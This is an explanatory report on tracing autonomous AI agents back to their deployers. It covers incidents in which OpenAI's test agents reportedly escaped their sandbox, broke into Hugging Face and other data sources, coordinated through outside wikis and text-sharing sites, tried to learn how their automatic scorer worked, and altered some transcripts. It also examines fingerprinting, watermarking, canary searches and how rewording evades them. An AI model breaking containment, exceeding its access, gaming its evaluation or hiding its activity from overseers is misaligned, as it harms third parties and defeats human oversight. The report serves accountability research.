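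According to NDTV, OpenAI first said that it could not respond meaningfully to research it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share the report in advance. But the company's spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face, and denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The spokesperson did not admit in either remark that the agents were OpenAI's, but a company with no connection to them would presumably have said so.

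In a statement on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, OpenAI admitted that the "wiki incident" was one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". It said it had regarded this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and as similar to cases it had already disclosed. Two days later, according to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki.

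This is much better evidence than the anonymous confession in the matplotlib case, because OpenAI had a reputation to lose and nothing obvious to gain by claiming someone else's agents. The words "our agents" also make it unlikely that a contractor was running them, although a company might conceivably describe a contractor's agents that way if they were run on its behalf.

OpenAI confirmed only part of what the researchers had inferred. It did not say how many agents were involved, whether the exercise was training or testing, or why the activity stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. The researchers' account of 21 and 22 June is therefore still an inference. Reuters' sources said only that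 officials had known for "weeks", which could mean that the staff who visited the wiki in June had not told them straight away.

### Following the traces to other sites

Other investigators soon began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Reuters reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups, whose methods Satter and Seetharaman describe in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many looked for strings of data that appeared on both DseWiki and another site at around the same time. Others compared usernames or searched for the same obscure questions, such as those about cancer rates in Iowa. A few also traced activity to Azure addresses.

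The sites they found included old hobbyist wikis, online text storage and link-shortening services at two universities. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. It also reports that the agents exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some to coordinate on the Iowa questions.

The investigators disagreed on how many sites were involved. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found information left by agents on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the total above 10. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the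 open web* (2026). These counts overlap, so they should not be added together.

A matching string can be good evidence that two sites hosted the same group of agents. If a long, unusual string appears on both within a few hours, coincidence is unlikely. A matching username is weaker evidence because names are easy to reuse. Neither match independently shows that OpenAI ran the group. That conclusion depends on how confident investigators already are that OpenAI ran the agents on DseWiki.

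Axios is more cautious than Reuters. It reports that nobody has traced most of the new sites to any company, that many of the finds consist of a few posts, and that much of the work has no independent confirmation. OpenAI's statement mentioned "several internet sites" without listing them. When Reuters asked how many there were, the company did not answer directly. It said it was carrying out a wider review and had so far found nothing else matching the severity or scale of the Hugging Face incident, which does not rule out smaller incidents.

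The people who run the sites had no better way to find out. Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

### Earlier activity and attempts to break in

Transluce, a nonprofit that works on AI oversight, examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). It found tens of thousands of queries that appeared to come from agents, most of them looking for statistics. It also found that agents had tried to break into three sources of public data after failing to get the data by ordinary means.

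| Target | Date in 2026 | Link to the DseWiki agents |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link |
| Data USA, a platform for US public data | 28 May | Shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Shared targets, tactics and timing |

Cable and colleagues directly linked only the second and third attempts to the agents that OpenAI had acknowledged. The Australian link is supported by a DseWiki message from 21 June, in which a user called "ResearchHelperY" asked other agents for prescription data from the same institute. This message is more useful than a name containing "OpenAI" because it connects the two sites by task and date.

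Cable and colleagues also report earlier activity, with varying confidence. On 6 March, an agent searching for Thai drug-enforcement statistics used increasingly elaborate methods as each attempt failed. One of its methods reappeared in thousands of requests from mid-April onwards, many of them aimed at the same data sources as the DseWiki agents. These requests fell sharply on the day the wiki went quiet. They also found simpler searches for theme park and Thai government data from November 2025, but are less confident that the same agents were responsible. The progression is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over successive training runs but, as they note, does not prove that this happened.

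Press coverage blurred some of these distinctions. Transluce's report connects the Australian and Data USA attempts to the DseWiki agents, but Jeremy Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, say that Transluce connected them to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Von Arx and her co-authors believe the DseWiki and Hugging Face agents were two separate groups, and OpenAI told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated. Both groups may have been OpenAI's, but treating them as one would mean wrongly counting evidence about either as evidence about the other.

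The most recent activity that Transluce found is the hardest to attribute. It ran until at least 16 September and, according to Kahn and Nolan, seems to have included failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, the stricter controls that the company announced on 18 August had not contained them. But by then the DseWiki researchers had published the agents' messages, so anyone could copy their names and habits. Imitation is a much more plausible explanation for a trace left in mid-September than for one left in May, and investigators should have more evidence than a resemblance before attributing the later trace to OpenAI.

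### What the erased records leave open

The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining the reported activity using only public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found that agents had probed more sites than earlier reports described, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. They also found that agents had reached systems that organisations use to test changes before publishing them, including one belonging to the Australian health institute. Some of those systems returned data, but as far as the investigators knew, all of it was already public.

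Majid and colleagues started from the premise that these were OpenAI's agents, so their work adds to what is known about the agents' behaviour more than it tests the attribution. Public data was also not enough for them to rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that someone had since erased or that outsiders could not read. Cable and colleagues, who faced a similar limit, saw no sign that any of the three break-in attempts had succeeded, but agents could have used private scans or another service without leaving a public record.

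The loss of many posts does not undermine the attribution to OpenAI, because thousands remain and the company has admitted that the agents were its own. Missing records do weaken a claim that no agent obtained private data, since a single lost record could have shown that one did.

The Australian case illustrates the difference. On the day Transluce published, the Australian government announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public information. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were involved. According to Kahn and Nolan, the government said that the attack took place in June and that it learned of the attack from OpenAI on 10 September.

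## Recognising the model from its output

Much of the attribution in the DseWiki case relied on network addresses, but outsiders often can't see any for an agent that acts through someone else's platform. Shambaugh, for example, had little more to go on than MJ Rathbun's words and the timing of its activity. Models differ in how they write and act, and researchers call a pattern that distinguishes one model from another a fingerprint. A developer can also deliberately add a pattern, called a watermark.

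### Habits in the text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell which of five chat models had written a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained an existing text-analysis model on 10,000 labelled responses per chat model and tested it on the rest. It classified 97.1% of them correctly, against 20% for guessing.

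Much of what identifies a model is its choice of words, since shuffling the words of each response hardly lowered accuracy. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses, so the models must differ in what they say too. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude was more direct. Simple instructions about style didn't hide the source either. In a test on four smaller models, limiting responses to one short paragraph lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and banning formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

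A system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) can make the model even harder to recognise. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, told five models to claim to be GPT-4o and ran a style classifier on their output alongside that of the real GPT-4o. The classifier was right 29.6% of the time, and identified each of the five models in fewer than a quarter of trials. This classifier was simpler, based on words and short phrases, so the prompt may not explain all the errors. Still, MJ Rathbun's soul document gave the agent a whole personality, which is a bigger change than a ban on bold type.

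Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues' classifier had to identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had produced a text, it was right only 59.8% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Further training also changes the patterns in a model's output. The classifier could tell the raw version of one Qwen model from the version trained to follow instructions 96.8% of the time, so samples from a published model may be a poor guide to a copy that a deployer has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own data. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's patterns, so a match could lead investigators to the wrong developer.

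These figures also hold only if the true source is on the list of candidates. A classifier trained on five models will assign a text to one of the five even if a sixth wrote it.

### Asking the agent questions

Investigators who can talk to an agent don't have to rely on whatever it happens to write. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, developed an early method of choosing questions that bring out the differences:

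1. Find questions whose answers vary a lot between models but stay similar when one model runs under different instructions and settings.
2. Put the questions to known models in many different set-ups, and train a classifier on the answers.
3. Put the same questions to the unknown system and run its answers through the classifier.

LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. One useful question was "What's the size of your training set?" Models usually make up the answer, but it differs between models. Some questions that reveal little alone were also useful in combination.

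Altered models are again hard to recognise. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on the harder task of matching 22 suspect models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 of them and in the top three for 11.

Asking an agent which model it runs on is the most obvious way to identify the model, but one of the least useful. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, a version of Google's Gemma gave GPT-3 as one of its answers, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "identity confusion" for such errors, including cases where a model names the wrong maker or claims another model's abilities. A likely cause is training text with many references to well-known chatbots.

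The problem persists in newer models. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a model's claim to come from one of those companies is especially weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues' experiment showed that a deployer can also tell a model to give a false name. The "OpenAI" usernames on DseWiki deserve the same caution.

### Recognising an agent by what it does

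Agents also click, scroll, type and run commands, and a website can record much of this without asking the agent anything. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with buttons, forms and delayed pop-ups, and sent six agent products and frameworks through it 30 times each. Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents produced nearly identical network traffic, so network data alone could not reliably tell them apart. Mouse movements and typing patterns distinguished all six every time.

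That perfect score comes from one site, one set of tasks and one version of each agent. It is also weak evidence that a model can be recognised, because three of the six frameworks ran the same model. Kang and colleagues were identifying the software around the model, much as Willison did when he recognised OpenClaw.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) kept the framework fixed and tested whether a classifier could identify which of 14 models was running research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. They measured this with F1, a score that falls when the classifier misses a model's sessions or assigns it another model's. The average across the 14 models was between 73% and 79% depending on the tasks, against about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of tasks. The classifier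 also needed a fairly long session, with an average F1 of 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred.

The timing of actions was the strongest clue. Random pauses between actions badly weakened the classifier, but it largely recovered once the researchers retrained it on sessions with pauses. Other changes had similar effects:

| What differed from the training data | Score with no change | Score after the change | Score after retraining on examples of the change |
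|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (6 models) | 80–83% | 10–21% | 74–81% |
| Prompt prescribing a fixed way to browse (4 models) | 92% | 44% | 96% |
| Website (14 models) | 71–81% | 26–30% | Not reported |

With an unfamiliar framework, the classifier did about as well as guessing. The fingerprint is therefore specific to a combination of model and framework, and investigators need to know the framework before they can identify the model. Retraining the classifier for a public framework like OpenClaw is feasible. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent about three days and $2,890 collecting their main data, and retraining took seconds. Doing the same for a deployer's private framework would be much harder, since nobody else could generate the examples.

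Two other methods get higher scores by looking more closely at how an agent uses its tools. Zhao and colleagues ask the agent to copy an awkward string of characters into a tool's input. Models split text into word fragments, called tokens, in different ways, so one model may copy a string correctly while another makes mistakes. The tool rejects malformed input, and the agent tries again. How the agent corrects the error helps to distinguish even models that split text identically. The method correctly identified six older models 96.0% of the time with 50 strings and 92.8% of the time with ten. In the 50-string test, the prompts told five of the models to claim to be GPT-4o.

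In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three pairs of tasks to see whether they check their edits, how they recover from a temporary failure, and what they do when a test contradicts the instructions. With separate training data for each of three frameworks, the method identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy.

Both methods are designed for customers who want to check that a service is running the model it advertises. These customers control the framework, or at least see the tool inputs and error messages, while an outsider in Shambaugh's position has no such access. The methods would be more useful to an investigator who had already obtained the deployer's set-up, but by then the investigator would know who the deployer was.

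### Unfamiliar models and mixtures

In a real incident, the model may be one that nobody has fingerprinted. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding unregistered models from the same families as the registered ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the registered and unregistered groups, was about 80%. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated that model's sessions from those of the listed models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, which is a modest result. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when listed, scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets when left out.

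A test with an 80% success rate can still produce many false matches. Suppose it accepts 80% of agents running on registered models and wrongly accepts 20% of those running on unregistered ones. If three-quarters of the agents tested run on unregistered models, then out of 100 agents the test accepts 20 correctly and 15 wrongly, so about 43% of its matches are false.

A classifier trained on whole sessions from single models may match an agent that switches models to the wrong model or to none. MJ Rathbun's deployer rotated between providers, and Chocron and colleagues cite an intruder who used Claude Code together with GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. A text classifier is better suited to these agents because it can examine each post separately. But it would at best identify the model that drafted the post, and a different model might have decided to attack Shambaugh.

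Fingerprints can also be forged. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint in order to overcharge customers. The same technique could make an attack look like the work of a rival's model.

### Watermarks

Watermarking adds a detectable pattern to a model's output instead of relying on the model's natural habits. The best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, nudges the model towards certain tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes the main steps. Before the model picks each token, a pseudorandom rule uses the text so far to put a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list". The software then raises the green tokens' scores so that the model is more likely to choose one. Readers notice nothing unusual, but someone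 with the secret key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

Unmarked text should contain green tokens at roughly the rate that chance predicts. The usual test, as *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives it, measures how far the count exceeds that rate:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Suppose a blog post has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. Without a watermark, the post would have 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = (80 − 50) ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. A detector with a threshold of 4 would report a watermark.

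If z is treated as normally distributed, unmarked text would score this high about once in 2 million tries. An exact calculation, assuming each token is independently green with probability 0.25, gives about once in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score produces more false positives than expected. The difference hardly matters for a single suspicious post, but a company that used this score as the threshold for checking 10 million unmarked texts of this length should expect about 22 false matches, rather than the 5 predicted by the normal curve.

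A watermark is much harder to detect in a short text. If 40% of the tokens in a 40-token post are green, z is 2.2, and between 2% and 3% of unmarked posts would score at least that high. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) also notes that detection needs a long enough stretch of text close to what the model produced.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because replacement words are green only as often as chance allows. In the 200-token example, rewriting half of the post would leave about 40 green tokens in the untouched half and 25 in the rest, lowering z to about 2.4. In practice z would probably fall further, since changing a word also changes the green lists for the words after it. A developer can push the model harder towards green tokens, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that this makes the text worse.

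Agents add a further difficulty because much of their output is strictly formatted commands. Zhao and colleagues argue that biasing the choice of tokens can break the syntax a tool requires. Wang and colleagues note that a text watermark may also disappear when a response becomes a tool call. Some newer designs therefore bias the agent's choice between equivalent actions instead of its choice of words.

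### From the model to the deployer

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, and thousands of deployers may use the same model. On DseWiki, a match to an OpenAI model would not have helped distinguish OpenAI from its customers.

An unreleased model is a partial exception, since hardly anyone outside its developer could have deployed it. But outsiders would have no samples from the model to compare the output with, so only the developer could confirm the match.

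The green-list watermark has the same limit, because it shows only that a text is marked. Wang and colleagues mention newer watermarks that can carry a longer message. A host could in principle use one to embed an account number, but the mark would still have to survive paraphrasing, and the investigator would need long enough passages.

Investigators who identify the model know whose records to ask for, at least when only one or two companies serve it. The host then has to find the right session among all its customers' calls, which is easier if the agent has read a canary. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, investigators can't be sure even which company to ask. Chocron and colleagues point out that a deployer who uses such a model through a hosting service still leaves account records. But several services may offer the same model, and the developer may have no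 connection with any of them. If the deployer runs the model on their own computer, there is no host to ask, and the deployer can leave out the watermark because they control how the model picks its tokens.

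## Matching an outside observation to an account in the host's records

Investigators who know which company served a model still need that company's records to identify the deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face matched an attack on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's internal records, largely by luck.

### What Hugging Face could see

Between 11 and 13 July, an intruder ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied private code and data. By the time the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent framework carried out the attack through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The framework appeared to be built on a security research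 tool. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model that never had any.

The agents had worked through other people's accounts, so the long log didn't identify the intruder. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that the agents logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and passed some traffic through a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. They kept files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and sent instructions to the captured servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Anyone tracing these accounts would first have reached people who had nothing to do with the attack.

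OpenAI had the other half of the evidence in its records, which covered both what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down beforehand. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. They had escaped through flaws in Artifactory, the program from which they downloaded software packages. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later statement that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in it. The "account" was therefore an internal evaluation at the company that had trained the models, and there was no customer to find.

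### How the two inquiries met

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to test agents using Artifactory as a message board. They let the test continue |
| 5 July | | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline, and cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The intruder breaks in | |
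| 16 July | Discloses the attack | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | An alert about odd activity on internal systems leads staff to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
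| 21 July | | Admits publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI thus first contacted the victim as a worried customer, asking about an attack by its own agents. Based on a conference talk by OpenAI, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, one day before the date given in the technical report.

The two replaced credentials suggested a match but did not prove one, because the agents had gathered some of their credentials from public pages, where another thief could also have found them. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence included the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. An outsider would have had little reason to know that hostname, and it may have meant nothing to Hugging Face until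 OpenAI recognised it. Neither detail appeared in the disclosure of 16 July, so the match rested on records the companies had kept before they compared them, rather than on OpenAI's interpretation of a published description.

But nobody had planned this comparison. OpenAI called to have some passwords changed, and the call might have come much later if the agents had not left their files in an account that OpenAI's staff were already examining. Chocron and colleagues cite the case as an example of the "agent attribution gap", because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

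OpenAI's earlier chances to notice were all inside its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realised its role only after reading Hugging Face's post, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. A spokeswoman said that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but, in the passage reproduced by the link blog skybrian, did not answer when asked what they were. OpenAI's own dates put the discovery four days after the post, which is consistent with Reuters' central point. Hugging Face had no way to speed this up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it told reporters that it had learned who was responsible only that week.

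### What outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

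With this material, Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct how the attack developed rather than infer it from the damage it caused. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) had given much the same explanation on 21 July. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick it. An investigator with only Hugging Face's log could hardly have distinguished these motives, since both would lead an agent to the same files.

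Wijk and colleagues could not check how OpenAI had discovered its responsibility, because OpenAI left its own investigation out of scope. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives those dates as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the start as 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so their work does not verify it. Because there was so much material, they also left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and the test agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

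None of that matters much for establishing whose agents these were, because OpenAI admitted the attack, Hugging Face held matching evidence, and three outsiders read the agents' own records of it. The account of who at OpenAI knew what between late June and 20 July is less well supported, because it comes almost entirely from the company and anonymous sources.

### Starting from the host's side

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. In September 2025, staff at Anthropic, which both develops and hosts Claude, had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The inquiry therefore started from activity on the host's own service rather than from an outside observation, and staff could see the accounts and prompts from the beginning. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations, and attributed the campaign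 with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. Chocron and colleagues, who call the group "suspected" state-sponsored, cite the campaign as evidence that even capable attackers depend on hosted models.

Some security researchers were unconvinced by the published evidence. They mainly objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise (details such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own logs). Anthropic also did not name the targets or explain what connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Critics also pointed out that a company selling AI benefits from stories about how capable its product is.

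These objections apply more to some of Anthropic's claims than to others. A host can readily tell which accounts sent which prompts, but it is less able to tell what happened afterwards on the targets' systems. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, so confirming a break-in takes evidence from the victim. Naming a government also requires linking an account to a person and that person to an employer, which prompts alone rarely do. Anthropic may have had good evidence for all its claims and good reasons to keep it private, such as protecting an investigation, but readers had to take the state attribution on trust. OpenAI's admission was easier to believe because it went against the company's own interests and Hugging Face could compare it with its own records.

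### A search that both sides can prepare for

Chocron and colleagues propose a procedure for making this match without relying on luck. Someone on the affected side plants canaries where the agent will read them. When the agent next calls its model, the canaries are recorded in the host's log alongside an account number. Canaries are part of the model's input, unlike watermarks, which are embedded in the text it writes.

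MJ Rathbun would have been a suitable target, since its deployer had it reading and answering comments on its code. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the canaries.** An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, receives the complaint. It draws up a list of properties that would look natural in the content the agent reads, picks *k* of them at random and keeps the selection secret.
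2. **Place them.** The authority writes the chosen properties into that content. For MJ Rathbun, this could be a maintainer's reply on GitHub.
3. **Note the time.** The authority records when the agent read the content and allows a margin on either side for queues and inaccurate clocks.
4. **Search.** It sends the secret selection and the time window to each participating host. The host counts how many of the *k* properties appear in the input of every session that was active in the window.
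5. **Report.** The host lists the sessions with at least *m* matches, starting with the highest. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the list back so that the authority can investigate further or go to court.

The host runs the search itself, so the authority never reads unrelated customers' conversations. Deployers don't have to register or identify themselves beforehand, an advantage over schemes that attach an identity to each agent. Because the host examines only sessions active in the window, the amount of work depends on how many there were, not on the size of its archive.

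Canaries are easiest to deliver to an agent that accepts messages. If the agent can't be contacted, the authority has to predict where it will go next, leave the canaries there, and have some way of detecting that the agent has read them. A scraper that returns to the same page every hour is predictable, but an intruder choosing which company to break into next may not be. If the prediction is wrong, the authority loses a chance to find the agent but doesn't implicate anybody else, because the agent never reads the canaries.

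### Exact strings and shared meanings

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference number in a support message. One such string is enough, so *k* and *m* are both 1, and the host only has to run a text search. When Chocron and colleagues tested this without evasion, the search recovered every reference code they put in a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's response.

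However, a string has to reach the model unchanged, and ordinary software may alter it. A phone agent's speech recognition can transcribe a code incorrectly, a browsing agent may reduce a page to a summary, and many agents compress older messages to save space. When the researchers ran marked web pages through common processing tools, simple extraction kept almost all the visible strings they report on, and extraction by a language model kept each of them in more than 60% of cases. Strings in visible text and file names survived better than strings in a page's hidden metadata.

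A deployer who wants to stay hidden can have software reword everything before it reaches the host, so the researchers recommend strings only for deployers who aren't trying to evade detection. For the rest, they use meaning-based canaries. These are properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the kind of organisation a web page belongs to. The host detects them with a small classifier that uses either the session's text or the model's internal activity.

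Many callers are angry, so anger alone doesn't identify a session, but a combination of properties can make one stand out. If the authority picks five properties from a list of 30, there are 142,506 possible combinations, so few sessions in a short window should match the chosen one by chance. The researchers estimated how often each candidate property occurs in normal content and kept those of moderate frequency, because very common properties would add little evidence and very rare ones might look suspicious to the agent's deployer.

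### How well it worked

The researchers tested meaning-based canaries in three settings. A small Qwen model wrote the synthetic conversations, which covered 41 everyday scenarios. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the cyber setting, an agent running on another small Qwen model tried to solve fifteen purpose-built hacking puzzles. All figures in this table are for five canaries.

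| | Conversations | Web pages | Cyber sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches required | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| True-positive rate, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| After general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| After informed rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Unmarked examples | 180,000 | About 200,000 | 150 |

The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that the host finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports. A stricter matching rule lowers both rates. For web pages, requiring all five matches cuts the false-positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 86.3%.

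General rewording barely reduced recovery outside conversations. In the informed test, the rewriting software also knew the full list of candidate properties, but not which ones the authority had picked. Recovery collapsed for conversations but fell much less for web pages, probably because a page expresses its purpose in many places, while a short chat may express a property only once. Placing more canaries helps but doesn't restore the original recovery rates.

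Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion makes the agent less effective, because the rewriting destroys information the agent needs. In a separate test with nine canaries per conversation, informed rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. A scammer's agent would work less well if it lost the name of a victim's bank or the sum the victim mentioned. In the cyber setting, the share of puzzles solved fell from 39% to 17% with six canaries and from 31% to 9% with seven.

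The cyber evidence for this penalty is weaker than those falls suggest. With five canaries, the setting used for the main results, the agent solved 21% of the puzzles without rewriting and 25% with it, so the penalty disappeared. Adding canaries without rewriting moved the solve rate to 50% in one run and 21% in another, against 46% on unmarked puzzles. The five-canary runs had 28 sessions each, and differences of this size may be mostly noise. The researchers acknowledge this, and also warn that the penalties and the lost matches come from different settings, so the results don't show how much performance an agent loses for a given amount of evasion.

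A deployer who knew the whole scheme could instead have the agent ignore anything that might contain canaries. The agent would then also ignore much ordinary content, which has the same properties. At stricter settings than those in the table, it would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked cyber sessions. A scam operation would struggle if it ignored five out of six replies, but an intruder may be able to manage without almost half of what it reads.

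There are also reasons to expect lower accuracy outside the laboratory:

- Synthetic conversations are probably more uniform than real ones, and a language model wrote the canaries into them.
- The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more to find. The researchers ran no comparison at equal length, so some of the apparent success may be due to length alone.
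- In the cyber setting, they discarded marked pages on which the classifier detected none of the planted properties. They also chose its sensitivity after seeing how each option performed.
- With 150 unmarked cyber sessions, one false match is worth about 0.7 percentage points. Even if there had been none at all, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a low false-positive rate matters, because a host runs a great many sessions at once and the authority usually wants at most one of them. The strictest web setting tested places seven canaries on a page and requires six for a match. It finds 76.7% of marked pages and wrongly reports 0.23% of unmarked ones.

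Suppose the host has 10,000 sessions in the window, each reading one page. The expected number of false matches is

10,000 × 0.0023 = 23

and the expected number of true matches is 0.767, if the agent is at this host at all. The share of matches that are right is therefore about

0.767 ÷ (0.767 + 23) = 3%

A test that wrongly flags one unmarked page in 435 still produces a list on which roughly 97% of the entries are false matches. If the authority doesn't know which company hosts the agent and sends the same request to four hosts of this size, it should expect 92 false matches.

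The real figure could be higher, because the 0.23% applies to a single page and a browsing agent may read many. A session that reads 20 pages in the window has 20 chances to match by accident. If those chances are independent, 4.5% of such sessions would match, or 450 out of 10,000.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that their search only identifies candidates, and compare its results to the alarms that security teams sort through every day. Whether 23 false matches are tolerable depends on what the host does next. In the case of the retailer's runaway price-checker, the host could look at two dozen sessions and see within minutes which one was flooding a supplier's website with requests. Suspending all two dozen customers or giving their names to the police would be indefensible.

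### Adding a second canary

The authority can repeat the exercise with a new secret selection, placed at a different time, and keep only the sessions that match again. The table assumes that the agent stays in one session and that the errors in each search are independent.

| Rule | Chance of finding the right session | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 77% | 23 | 3% |
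| Two searches, both must match | 59% | 0.05 | 92% |
| Three searches, at least two must match | 86% | 0.16 | 84% |

The second search turns a nearly useless list into strong evidence, because an unrelated session would have to match by chance in both searches. However, the correct session can also be missed in either search. A third search recovers most of those misses with a small increase in false matches.

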